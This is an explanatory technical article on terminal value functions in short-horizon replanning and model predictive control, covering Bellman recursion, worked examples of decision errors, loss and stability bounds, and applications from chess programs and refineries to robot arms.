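# Terminal value functions in short-horizon planning: what they decide and how they fail

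## What is short-horizon replanning, and what stands in for the future it cannot see?

Short-horizon replanning is a way of making a long series of decisions without working out the whole series in advance. A planner simulates a fixed number of future steps, finds the best sequence of actions over those steps, and carries out only the first action. Then it checks the actual state and plans again from there. The method is also called receding-horizon control. Control engineers call their version, which minimises an objective function subject to constraints, model predictive control (MPC). Oil refineries have used it since the 1970s, and trucks, robots and chess programs use the same method or a close variant.

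The planning horizon, H, is the number of steps the planner simulates. Designers keep it short because every extra step takes computing time and small prediction errors accumulate. An action's consequences continue past step H, so the planner needs a number for the final state of its plan to stand in for everything that comes afterwards. This number is called the terminal value, or the terminal cost when the planner minimises costs instead of maximising rewards. It is only one term at the end of a sum, but when the horizon is short it often determines what the planner does now.

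### What a state is worth

A state is a description of the situation complete enough to predict what each action will lead to. For a truck it might be the positions and speeds of the vehicles nearby, and for chess it is roughly the board and whose turn it is. Taking action a in state s yields a stage reward, r(s, a), and leads to a next state, s′. A policy, π, is a rule that picks an action in every state. The book-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that control engineers call the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and count costs instead of rewards. A cost is a reward with the sign flipped, so results from one field apply in the other.

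Later rewards usually count for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Discounting keeps an endless sum of bounded rewards finite when γ is below 1, and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, the agent maximises only its immediate reward.

Add up the discounted rewards that a policy collects from state s onwards, averaging if chance plays a part, and the result is the value of that policy, V^π(s). The optimal value function, V*(s), is the same total when every later action is the best one available. Both obey a recursion called the Bellman equation. In words, the value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. In symbols:

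V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ V^π(s′)

V*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ V*(s′) ]

Anyone who has V* needs to look only one step ahead. V* is known for Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes the test: if the pile sizes are written in binary, one above the other, and every column holds an even number of ones, the player about to move has a lost position. A program can try each legal move, apply the test to the result, and never make a mistake. Chess has no known test of this kind. Shannon estimated that a machine playing out one variation per microsecond to the end of the game would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Most planning problems people care about are like chess in this respect.

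### The objective and the loop

So the planner uses an estimate, V̂, and puts H simulated steps in front of it. Starting from the current state s₀, it searches for the actions a₀, a₁ and so on that maximise

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γ^(H−1) r(s_(H−1), a_(H−1)) + γ^H V̂(s_H)

The later states come from a dynamics model, which predicts what each action does. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) gives the most general account of this scheme, covering control systems and game programs in the same framework. It uses costs, so the maximum becomes a minimum. *MODIP* (2026), a method that plans inside a learned model and also learns V̂, uses the sum exactly as written above.

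The planner then goes round a loop:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Search for the best H-step sequence.
3. Carry out its first action.
4. Throw the rest away and return to the measurement.

The system discards most of each plan because the plan came from a model, and the model is always somewhat wrong. Replanning from a fresh measurement stops the errors from accumulating. *AdaReP* (2026) describes a variant that carries out several planned actions before it replans. Either way, the system rarely reaches the state where a given plan ended, so the terminal value scores a state the system may never visit. It affects behavior only by influencing the actions taken before the next replanning.

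This objective comes from expanding the Bellman equation for V*. Substituting the equation for the V* on its own right-hand side gives two rewards followed by γ²V*, and repeating this until there are H rewards gives the H-step objective with V* as the terminal value. A planner with V̂ = V* and a correct model therefore picks an optimal first action at any horizon, even H = 1. *Learned Terminal Costs for Short-Horizon Model Predictive Control of Autonomous Trucks* (2026) makes the same point about highway driving, where V* holds "exactly the information the MPC lacks" beyond its last step. The paper restricts the claim to problems with no constraints past the horizon, because nobody can compute the ideal terminal cost exactly when such constraints apply.

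At the opposite extreme, a horizon long enough to cover the whole task makes V̂ irrelevant. Practical planners fall in between, and their behaviour depends on the horizon and the estimate together, as *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes. Bertsekas describes looking H steps ahead with V̂ as equivalent to looking one step ahead with a better estimate, obtained by applying the Bellman equation to V̂ H − 1 times. When γ is below 1, each application shrinks the largest possible error.

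### A worked example: grab or invest

Suppose an agent must choose once between grabbing, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and nothing after that, and investing, which gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and then 10. The discount factor is 0.9, and the planner looks two steps ahead.

Investing is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 today, because its payoff of 10 arrives three steps after the first step, while grabbing is worth 1. But a two-step planner simulates only investing's first two rewards, which are both zero. If it also uses V̂ = 0, it scores investing at 0 and grabbing at 1, so it chooses grabbing.

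The true value of the state after two invested steps is 9, because the next reward is 0 and the one after it is 10, discounted once. Putting 9 into the objective gives 0.81 × 9 = 7.29, the correct value. A less accurate estimate can still lead to the right choice, because the planner chooses to invest whenever 0.81 × V̂ exceeds 1, which happens when V̂ is above about 1.235.

| Horizon H | V̂ after investing | Score of grabbing | Score of investing | Choice |
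|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | grab |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.97 | grab |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1 | 1.05 | invest |
| 2 | 9 (true value) | 1 | 7.29 | invest |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 7.29 | invest |

The size of the error in V̂ alone does not determine whether a decision will change. An estimate of 1.3 is too low by 7.7 and does no harm, but with an estimate of 1.2 the agent loses most of the reward it could have had. The threshold is correct only if the planner correctly gives 0 to the state after grabbing. If V̂ were too high by the same amount in both states, the errors would cancel and the choice would stay the same.

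In the first row, the planner grabs because the payoff lies past the end of its simulation and V̂ doesn't account for it. Heavy discounting isn't the cause, since investing is worth more than grabbing at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.4, investing would be worth only 0.64, and grabbing would be the better choice. Extending the horizon to four steps fixes the mistake without any value estimate, but only because the 10 happens to fall within those four steps.

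### What designers use instead of V*

The simplest stand-in is zero, which makes the controller plan as if the world ended at step H. This can work if the horizon is long or the stage rewards already favor actions that are good in the long run. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) compared a zero terminal cost with a learned one on a tracking task, using the same horizon, model, stage cost and constraints, and matched disturbances. The learned cost cut squared tracking error by 77 to 86 percent across five training runs. Only the terminal cost differed, so the improvement can be attributed to it, though the result covers just one task.

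A designer can also write the estimate by hand. Shannon's example for chess gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, subtracts half a point for each weak pawn, and adds a tenth for each legal move available. Engineers often solve an easier version of the problem, for example by replacing nonlinear dynamics with linear approximations or dropping some constraints, and use its optimal cost as the terminal cost of the real one.

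When the task is to reach a goal, the remaining distance is an obvious candidate for the terminal value. Hatch and Boots (2021), in *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control*, get it from a route planner that searches backwards from the goal and builds a tree of points, each labelled with its distance to the goal. The controller links the last state of a simulated trajectory to nearby points in the tree and uses the smallest total distance. If the robot is pushed off course, the controller can use a different part of the tree without rerunning the route planner.

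A rollout takes a simple policy that already works tolerably well and simulates what would happen if it took over at the last planned step. The estimate is then V^π for that policy, and the planner is meant to improve on the policy. Bertsekas calls rollout simple and very reliable; its main drawback is that running the simulations in real time can be slow.

Model-based reinforcement learning now usually uses a learned terminal value function. A neural network trains on past experience and returns a value for any state in one quick calculation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts two well-known planners, PETS and TD-MPC2. PETS has no terminal value, so it must simulate further to pick up distant rewards, and its model errors compound as it does. TD-MPC2 avoids most of this problem by adding a learned value at the end of a short simulation. Because the training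 data come from particular policies, it is not obvious which policy's future the network predicts. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* (2026) applies the learned value to every point along the simulated path, not only the end.

Agents built on language models plan in text, and their estimate may come from a model that scores how promising a partial solution looks. A human overseer can also supply the estimate by judging how useful an action will be before its outcome is known. The agent then treats this approval as the value of everything that follows the action.

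### Chess programs, refineries and AlphaZero

Shannon's 1950 paper on chess already described the main parts of short-horizon replanning: search to a fixed depth, score the positions there with an approximate function, and play the move that leads to the best score. But halfway through an exchange of queens, one side is briefly a queen ahead, and a score that counts pieces at that moment is meaningless. Shannon concluded that a program should apply the scoring function only in quiet positions.

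Two decades later, programs still had this problem. Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, called it the horizon effect and traced it to an interaction between the evaluation function and the rule for stopping the search. Berliner's thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), works through an example. White's bishop is about to be trapped, and a program searching three half-moves ahead plays a pawn advance that Black must answer. This pushes the loss of the bishop just outside the search, so the program scores the bishop as saved. On the next turn the threat is still there, and the program gives up something else to delay it again. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and ruin a winning position. Programs also made the opposite error, as grabbing does in the example above. They took a gain early when waiting would have made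 it larger, because the search ignored any gain that arrived after its last move.

Control engineers developed the loop independently. Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, find a moving-horizon controller in a 1963 paper by Propoi and a clear description of the measure, compute and repeat cycle in a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus. Richalet and colleagues reported industrial applications in 1976, including one that saved $150,000 a year on a refinery column. At Shell, the method was called dynamic matrix control. Skogestad and Adams (2025), in *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control*, credit it to the engineer Charles Cutler, who set it out in a 1969 thesis proposal. Cutler got the chance to test it in 1973, when a strike left him locked in a New Orleans refinery for three or four months with the authority to experiment on the plant.

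Later game-playing programs used learned evaluations. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, combined a neural network with a short search and, in its 1996 version, rollouts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, whose network learns from games against itself to predict the expected result from any position. In 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading program with a hand-tuned evaluation, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. It examined about 80 thousand positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

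Bertsekas argues that AlphaZero and MPC have essentially the same architecture, a search over a limited horizon with an estimate at the end, although AlphaZero must also reckon with an opponent. He gives most of the credit for its strength to the long search and treats the trained network as secondary, pointing out that the network playing on its own, without search, is much weaker. The match against Stockfish cannot settle this, because the two programs differed in their search methods as well as their evaluations. The truck study, on the other hand, calls the terminal cost "the effective design variable" and the horizon length the lesser concern. I suspect

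 the disagreement is mostly about how far each planner looks. AlphaZero searches many moves deep, while the truck controller plans only a few steps. In the grab-or-invest problem the terminal value decides everything at H = 2 and nothing at H = 4.

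## How wrong can the terminal value be before the decisions change?

In the grab-or-invest problem, an estimate 7.7 too low did no harm, while one 7.8 too low made the agent lose most of its reward. How much error a planner can tolerate depends on how close its options are in value, how far it looks ahead, and how often it replans.

### Exact values need the right discount factor

If V̂ = V* and the model is correct, planning at any horizon gives an optimal first action, provided the planner and V* use the same γ. Suppose an agent can take 50 now and stop, or collect 1 at every step forever. At γ = 0.99 the steady income is worth 100, so the agent should turn down the 50. Now suppose V̂ comes from a network trained with γ = 0.9. The network values the income at 10, which is exactly right for that discount factor, but a one-step planner that discounts at 0.99 then scores the income at 1 +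 0.99 × 10 = 10.9 and takes the 50. The planner makes the same mistake at every horizon up to 58 steps.

This mismatch is easy to make because control engineers usually plan without discounting, while reinforcement learning algorithms usually train with it. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* avoids it by training its value network without discounting too.

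### When a constant error matters

If every plan runs for exactly H steps, adding a constant c to V̂ adds γ^H × c to every score and changes no decision, because only differences in V̂ between end states matter. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer, 2012) therefore measures error by its span, which is the largest error minus the smallest. If V̂ is 1,000 too high everywhere, its value error ε is 1,000 but its span is 0, and the planner still chooses optimal actions. The span is never more than 2ε.

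Without discounting, V* + c solves the Bellman equation whenever V* does, so the equation cannot determine the constant c. The robot-arm study sets the constant during training by penalising the network for any nonzero value at goal states, where the robot can rest at zero cost.

Adding a constant c to the terminal value does harm when some plans can end early. A plan that finishes the task before step H normally gets no terminal value, because nothing follows a finished task, so the constant changes only the scores of plans that keep going. This biases the planner towards carrying on if c is positive and towards stopping if c is negative.

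In the simplest case, an agent can finish a task, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives 0 and leaves the state unchanged. With γ = 0.9, the agent should finish immediately, and V* of the waiting state is 10. A planner with horizon H compares finishing now, worth 10, with waiting through the whole plan, worth γ^H × V̂. Finishing later within the plan is worth at most 9, so it is never the best option. The planner therefore waits if V̂ exceeds 10/γ^H.

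| Horizon H | Planner waits if V̂ exceeds | Overestimate needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 2 | 12.3 | 23% |
| 3 | 13.7 | 37% |

Once the agent waits, it waits forever and never collects anything, because waiting leaves the state unchanged and the next round of planning gives the same result. Waiting once and then finishing would have lost only 1, but the agent repeats the mistake at every step, so the total loss is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

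Underestimates do no harm here, since even a planner with V̂ = −1,000 finishes at once. In the grab-or-invest problem, only underestimates did harm. The tolerance for overestimates shrinks as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99 the three thresholds are 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3, and with no discounting, any overestimate makes the agent wait forever at any horizon.

### The most that one decision can lose

The same reasoning gives a general limit. Each plan's score includes V̂ once, at step H, multiplied by γ^H, so if V̂ is never off by more than ε, no score is off by more than γ^H × ε. In the worst case, the chosen plan's score is too high by that amount and the best alternative's is too low by the same amount, so the chosen action can be worse than the best one by at most 2γ^H × ε.

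If the best action's true value exceeds every other action's by more than 2γ^H × ε, an error of size ε in the terminal value cannot change the decision. If the margin is smaller, the error might change it.

Losses then accumulate over time. A one-step planner can lose up to 2γε now, the same again at the next step, discounted by γ, and so on, for a total of at most

2γε / (1 − γ).

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, credit this bound to a 1994 paper by Singh and Yee. It cannot be improved in general, because there are problems of every size in which the planner loses exactly this much (*Plan Online, Learn Offline*, 2018). In the waiting problem at H = 1, ε is 1.11 at the threshold and the bound is 20, twice the actual loss, because V̂ is wrong in only one direction. Replacing 2ε with the span gives a bound of exactly 10, the actual loss.

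### Replanning makes the guarantee weaker

For longer horizons there are two formulas in circulation, with different denominators:

- 2γ^H × ε / (1 − γ^H)
- 2γ^H × ε / (1 − γ)

They look like rival bounds on the same planner, but they describe different ones. The formula with 1 − γ^H applies to a planner that carries out all H steps of its plan before making another. It risks losing 2γ^H × ε once every H steps. The formula with 1 − γ applies to a planner that replans after every step, which takes the same risk at every step. With γ = 0.99, ε = 1 and an exact model, the difference is large:

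| Horizon H | Bound if the planner completes each plan | Bound if it replans every step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | 198 |
| 10 | 19 | 181 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 73 |

The more favorable bound, the one with 1 − γ^H, often appears in work on planners that do replan. Sikchi and colleagues give it in their main theorem for LOOP, a method that searches for a new plan at every time step. Their appendix, however, states that in the proof "the policy does not perform any replanning after taking its initial actions". *Plan Online, Learn Offline* states the same bound for a planner that executes one action and then replans, though its proof also assumes that the planner executes the whole plan. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) repeats the bound as a lemma about H-step lookahead, without the no-replanning condition.

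The better bound does not extend to replanning, because Scherrer constructed a problem in which replanning every step loses the full amount. In a version with round numbers, an agent stands at position 10 of a corridor that runs down to 0. It can stay where it is, with a penalty of 1.8, or move to position 9 with no penalty. After moving, it drifts down one position per step, again with no penalty, and comes to rest at 0. The agent should leave at once, and V* is zero everywhere.

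Now let V̂ be 1 too low at position 0 and 1 too high everywhere else. If a ten-step planner at position 10 leaves immediately, its plan ends at position 0 and scores −0.904. If it stays for one step and then leaves, its plan ends at position 1 and scores −1.8 + 0.904 = −0.896, which is slightly better, so it stays. If it completed this plan, it would lose 1.8 once and then leave. But on the next step it is still at position 10 and makes the same plan again, so it never leaves. It loses 1.8 per step forever, a discounted total of 180, while the bound for completed plans is 19.

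*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) proves a result that covers both formulas and the cases between them. With exact calculations, a planner that looks H steps ahead and executes m of those steps before replanning loses at most 2γ^H × ε / (1 − γ^m). In the example above, with H = 10, the bound is 181 for m = 1, 91 for m = 2, 37 for m = 5 and 19 for m = 10.

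The comparison assumes a perfect model, so new measurements add no information and replanning only exposes each step to V̂'s errors again. Designers replan mainly because their models are imperfect, so none of this is a good argument for replanning less often.

### Why actual losses are usually smaller

These numbers are upper bounds on the loss, and they are often too loose to be useful. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the best possible total is 100, so no policy can lose more than 100, and a guarantee of losing at most 181 adds no information. With ε = 1, an error of only 1 percent of the range, the bound for replanning drops below 100 only when the horizon reaches 69 steps.

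The guarantee is loose partly because ε is the largest error over all states, including states that no sensible plan ends in. ε also includes any constant added to every state's value, even when that constant doesn't affect decisions. For rewards between 0 and 1, V̂ = 0 can be off by 100, while V̂ = 50 everywhere can be off by at most 50. When all plans have the same length, both estimates produce the same behaviour, but the second has a guarantee twice as tight.

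The loss also reaches the bound only if V̂ is too high after the wrong action and too low after the right one, by the full ε, at every decision. This happens in the corridor because the agent returns to the same state each time. An agent that keeps moving will usually encounter errors of mixed sign, and if two competing plans end in similar states, a smooth network probably makes similar errors on both, which mostly cancel. (Search works against this by favouring end states that V̂ overrates, as a later section discusses.) Where the best action is better than the others by a wide margin, the errors don't change the choice, so the loss is zero.

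Scherrer and Lesner say that practitioners commonly believe bounds of this type are conservative, but they prove that a closely related one is tight. Both can be true, because a bound that is tight in the worst case can still be conservative for typical problems.

### Lookahead as a Newton step

Bertsekas is more optimistic about the same error. He shows that one-step lookahead is exactly one step of Newton's method for solving the Bellman equation, with V̂ as the guess and the true cost of the resulting policy as the improved answer. Newton's method solves an equation by replacing a curve with its tangent line at the current guess and using the line's solution as the next guess. Near the solution, each step roughly squares the error.

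A small control problem makes this concrete. The state is a number x, the controller adds u to it at each step, and each step costs x² + u², without discounting. The optimal cost is K* × x² with K* = 1.618. A designer who doesn't know this uses a terminal cost of K̂ × x². For any guess K, one application of the Bellman equation returns 1 + K/(1 + K), which is a curve, and K* is the point where the curve's output equals its input. The controller's own cost obeys a Bellman equation too, but since its policy is fixed, that equation is a straight line, and the line touches the curve at K̂. Solving the line gives the controller's true cost:

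| Terminal K̂ | True cost of one-step controller (multiple of x²) | Excess over optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | |
| 0.1 | 5.81 | 259% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 24% |
| 1 | 1.667 | 3.0% |
| 1.5 | 1.619 | 0.06% |
| 3 | 1.667 | 3.0% |
| 10 | 1.842 | 14% |

A terminal cost that is 38 percent too low (K̂ = 1) leads to a loss of only 3 percent. Cutting the error about fivefold, to K̂ = 1.5, cuts the loss nearly fiftyfold. The bounds in the previous sections shrink only in proportion to ε, so the loss falls much faster than they guarantee. Because the control here can vary smoothly, a small error in V̂ moves u slightly away from the minimum of a smooth cost curve, where the cost barely changes. The waiting problem has no options between finishing and waiting, so its loss jumps from 0 to 10.

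The table also shows that setting K̂ too low can do far more harm than setting it too high. Even an enormous K̂ raises the cost by at most 24 percent, but with K̂ = 0 the controller never moves x, so the cost keeps accumulating forever. Bertsekas points out that the curve is relatively flat above K*, so overestimating the cost does fairly little harm in problems like this one.

Each extra step of lookahead improves the guess by applying the Bellman equation to it once before the Newton step. With K̂ = 0, a two-step controller behaves like a one-step controller with K̂ = 1, and a three-step controller behaves like a one-step controller with K̂ = 1.5. Two extra steps therefore take the controller from an infinite cost to within 0.06 percent of the optimal cost.

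This holds only if the terminal cost starts, or ends up after the extra steps, in the region from which Newton's method converges. Outside that region, the controller may perform badly or fail to stabilise the system. Bertsekas gives this as the typical reason for poor performance when the model is good. If the value network is too small to represent a function inside the region, more data won't help, and the designer needs a bigger network or a longer lookahead.

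The planner must also handle the first step precisely, because only that step is the Newton step. It can treat later steps more crudely. For example, a planner facing random disturbances can replace them with typical values from the second step on with little loss in performance, but doing so on the first step loses most of the benefit. Bertsekas warns that Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a plan by sampling promising branches, often discards options at the first step, where discarding them does the most harm.

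Bertsekas cites a stronger result for problems with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1. With a long enough lookahead, the policy is exactly optimal, however bad V̂ is. In the waiting problem with V̂ = 1,000, this takes a lookahead of 44 steps. Short-horizon planners are used because looking that far ahead is often impractical, so the result is of limited help in practice.

### When the model is wrong too

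So far the model has been exact, and on that assumption a longer horizon can only improve the guarantees. A learned model makes mistakes, and they accumulate along the plan. The full theorem in LOOP bounds the loss by

2 / (1 − γ^H) × [ C + ε_p/2 + γ^H × ε ].

Here ε_p is how far the search falls short of the best plan, and C is the term for model error. The largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states is ε_m. After t steps, up to t × ε_m of the probability may be in the wrong place, so the planner's estimate of the reward at step t can be off by up to t × ε_m × R_max, where R_max is the largest possible reward. C is the discounted sum of these errors over the plan, plus a similar error for the terminal value.

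Sikchi and colleagues conclude that planning several steps ahead pays off when the value function is worse than the model, which they expect when data are scarce. The algebra makes the trade-off clearer than their formula does. If V̂ can be as large as R_max/(1 − γ), the most that any policy could earn, then C + γ^H × ε simplifies to

(1 − γ^H) × A + γ^H × ε, where A = γ × ε_m × R_max / (1 − γ)².

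This is a weighted average of the model's error and the value function's error. A short horizon puts nearly all the weight on V̂, and a long one shifts it to the model. With γ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and a model that misplaces one thousandth of the probability at each step, A is 9.9. The most by which the planner can misjudge a plan is then:

| Value error ε | H = 1 | H = 10 | H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
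| 1 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.6 |
| 30 | 29.8 | 28.1 | 17.3 |

The planner should look one step ahead if V̂ is better than the model, and as far as it can if V̂ is worse. The bound is a weighted average of their two errors, so no horizon in between does better than both extremes. This also holds for a planner that replans every step, because the bound on its total loss divides by 1 − γ at every horizon. LOOP's denominator shifts the result towards long horizons, because a planner that carries out each plan in full makes fewer plans.

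*Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tightens the model-error term by using half the gap between the highest and lowest costs and values instead of their magnitudes. Adding a constant to all the costs or values therefore doesn't change this term either.

*Suboptimality analysis of receding horizon quadratic control with unknown linear systems* (Shi, Tsiamis and De Schutter, 2023) finds the same all-or-nothing pattern in a much more careful analysis. It studies linear systems with quadratic costs, as in the example with K̂, but with many dimensions, random disturbances and an imperfect model. When the model is exact, the paper's bound on the loss grows with the square of the terminal error and shrinks exponentially with the horizon, which fits the Newton picture. The bound shrinks faster once the horizon exceeds the controllability index,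 roughly the number of steps the controls need to influence every part of the state. With model error, the bound is lowest either at H = 1 or as H goes to infinity, depending on which error dominates. A zero terminal cost always favours the long horizon, since a one-step controller with no terminal cost does nothing.

The horizon that minimises a bound on the loss may not minimise the loss itself, so Shi and colleagues also ran simulations. They generated five random systems with ten state variables and two controls, and perturbed the model and terminal cost of each five times. Most of the 25 resulting controllers did best at one step or at the longest horizons. A few did best in between, including one at H = 2 and one at H = 3, but their advantage over a long horizon was small. Performance levelled off for all 25 once the horizon passed the controllability index, which was 5. So even when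 theory favours an infinite horizon, a few steps may give nearly all the benefit.

The pattern held in these simulations even though the model errors were larger than the theorem allows. However, the systems were linear and unconstrained, and Shi and colleagues recommend the bound for qualitative insight, not as a practical error estimate.

### A learned value function on a robot arm

*Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* tests how far planning can make up for an inaccurate value function on harder problems. Its controller combines trajectory optimisation with a neural network that approximates the terminal cost. Trajectory optimisation adjusts a whole sequence of controls step by step to lower its cost while respecting hard constraints.

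A controller had to swing a simulated pendulum upright with a weak motor. Its total cost was 4.57 with a one-step horizon, 4.50 with ten steps and 4.41 with twenty. Going from one step to twenty reduced the cost by only 3.5 percent, so the learned value was already good enough for one-step planning to work.

The researchers then simulated a seven-joint industrial arm reaching for targets, testing each controller from 1,000 random starting states. They used a 200-step planner as a near-perfect reference. Longer horizons again brought the cost closer to the reference. To test whether their training method caused the remaining error, they trained a second network directly on the reference values. It did only slightly better, and it also improved with a longer horizon. They attribute the remaining error to the limits of the network. Planning a few steps ahead can reduce this kind of error without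 retraining.

The real arm had to move back and forth between two points with a thin rod in the way. The planning horizon was ten steps of 50 milliseconds, or half a second. Without a terminal cost, the arm tried to pass under the rod and got stuck. With the learned value as its terminal cost, it went over the top. Its cost rose faster at first because lifting the arm takes effort, and a half-second plan without a terminal cost leaves out the later benefit of the detour. Both controllers started their search from the same guess and differed only in the terminal cost.

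*Plan Online, Learn Offline* reports a similar result for a simulated humanoid lying on the floor. With a short horizon and no learned value, the humanoid quickly sat up but never found the movements needed to stand. It stood up consistently when the planner used a learned value with the same horizon.

The arm's planner could not make up for every error in the terminal value. With the rod at angles outside the training data, the controller still satisfied its constraints but no longer reliably found a way around. Simulating half a second ahead was enough to keep the arm from hitting the rod, because a collision would happen within that time. Most of the route over the rod lies beyond that half second, where the controller depended entirely on the network's estimate.

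## When does a poor terminal cost make a controlled system unstable?

The robot arm that got stuck under the rod without a terminal cost failed fairly mildly, because it didn't drift away from its target. Many systems do drift away when they get too little correction. A balancing robot, for example, falls over. In such a system, a terminal cost that is too low can let the error grow without limit, even though each plan is optimal over its own horizon.

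Control engineers call a closed loop stable if a state that starts near the target stays near it, and asymptotically stable if the state also converges to the target.

### A system that doubles its own error

Let x be the distance from the target, and suppose it doubles at every step unless the controller intervenes, so the next state is 2x + u. Each step costs x² + u², the terminal cost is p × x², and there is no discounting. A one-step planner picks the u that minimises

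x² + u² + p(2x + u)².

The minimum is at u = −2px/(1 + p), which makes the next state 2x/(1 + p). The closed loop multiplies the error by 2/(1 + p) at every step, so the error shrinks only if p is greater than 1. At p = 0.5, the controller pushes the state toward zero, but the error still grows by a third per step.

The exact weight solves the Bellman equation p = 1 + 4p/(1 + p), which gives p = 2 + √5, or about 4.236. The table compares the planner's predicted cost from x = 1 with the cost it actually incurs.

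| Terminal weight p | Error multiplied each step by | Predicted cost | Actual long-run cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.33 | infinite |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | infinite |
| 1.2 | 0.91 | 3.18 | 12.6 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 5.00 |
| 4.236 (exact) | 0.38 | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 4.81 | 4.67 |
| no limit | 0 | 5 | 5 |

At p = 1.2 the weight is 72 percent too low and the cost triples, while at p = 20 it is too high by a factor of almost five and the cost rises by only 10 percent. Even an infinite weight adds only 18 percent, because it makes the controller cancel the whole error in one step, which has a finite cost. A weight that is too low penalizes leftover error too little, so the controller keeps leaving some, and the system doubles it.

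In *Model Predictive Control with and without Terminal Weight*, Chen (2020) solves the same one-step problem for any scalar system. If the next state is ax + bu, the control penalty is r × u² and the terminal weight is p, each step multiplies the state by ar/(r + b²p). The weight needed for stability therefore rises with the system's growth rate |a| and the control penalty r. If |a| is below 1, the system settles without control, so p = 0 is enough.

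This asymmetry is specific to the example, in which a single unlimited control acts directly on a single error. Chen also describes a system that behaves the opposite way. An agent on a plane drifts home if left alone, and its one control shifts both of its coordinates at once. A one-step controller that always chooses the move ending closest to home increases the agent's distance from home by about 3 percent per step. Each move leaves the agent on a line where the agent's dynamics push it outwards, and from that line even the best single move ends farther from home.

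That controller effectively has an enormous terminal weight, because its cost depends only on where the plan ends. If the control cost is u² and the terminal cost is p times the squared distance, the loop is stable from p = 0 up to about 1.38 and unstable above that. Either looking two steps ahead or cutting the weight on the second coordinate to 0.52 stabilizes the original controller. The second change shows that the instability comes from the shape of the terminal cost as well as its size.

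### Terminal cost, terminal set and local controller

The classical way to guarantee stability has three ingredients. They are a terminal cost F, a terminal set Ω around the target in which every plan must end, and a local controller k that works inside Ω. They have to meet two requirements:

- Starting anywhere in Ω, the local controller respects all limits and keeps the state in Ω.
- Each step it takes there lowers F by at least the stage cost of that step. In symbols, F(next state) ≤ F(x) − ℓ(x, k(x)), where ℓ is the stage cost.

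The terminal set matters because real controls have limits. If |u| can't exceed 1 in the doubling system, no controller can bring back an error above 1, and p × x² far underestimates the cost there for any p. With the exact weight, the best local controller is u = −1.618x, which stays within the limit as long as |x| is at most 0.618, so that interval can serve as Ω.

The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which is a quantity that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. Lecture slides by Rawlings (2025) give the precise definition and the theorem that a system with such a function is asymptotically stable. In MPC, the cost of the planner's own best plan, J*, plays this role, for the following reason:

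1. From state x₀ the planner finds its best plan, which costs J*(x₀) and ends at some state x_H in Ω.
2. It carries out the first action and pays ℓ(x₀, u₀). If the model is exact, the system arrives at x₁ as predicted.
3. One possible plan from x₁ is to finish the old plan and then add one step of the local controller. The new plan has the right length, and it ends in Ω because the local controller never leaves Ω.
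4. This plan drops the cost ℓ(x₀, u₀) that has already been paid. It adds the stage cost of the extra step and replaces F(x_H) with F at the new end state. By the second requirement, the additions come to zero or less.
5. The planner's new best plan costs no more than this one, so J*(x₁) ≤ J*(x₀) − ℓ(x₀, u₀).

J* falls at every step by at least the stage cost just incurred. Since J* can't fall below zero, the stage costs must shrink towards zero, and the state must approach the target. Adding up all the steps also shows that the total cost never exceeds J*(x₀), the cost predicted at the start. This is consistent with the table, where the actual cost is below the prediction at p = 20 but four times the prediction at p = 1.2.

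In the doubling system, the second requirement holds only when p is at least 4.236. Weights between 1 and 4.236 lack this guarantee, but the closed loop is stable for every p above 1. The recipe requires a terminal cost at least as high as the true cost, whereas the error bounds in the previous section apply equally to overestimates and underestimates.

### Building the ingredients for a nonlinear system

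Chen and Allgöwer (1998), in *A Quasi-Infinite Horizon Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Scheme with Guaranteed Stability*, gave a practical way to find the terminal cost F and the terminal region Ω. The designer linearizes the system at the target and computes a good linear controller for it. A standard matrix equation, with some margin built in, then gives a quadratic F. To find Ω, the designer takes the largest region where the linear controller stays within the input limits and shrinks it until the margin covers the linearization error. Inside Ω, F is an upper bound on the cost of running the linear controller forever. The scheme is called "quasi-infinite" because F accounts for the cost beyond the finite horizon that the planner simulates.

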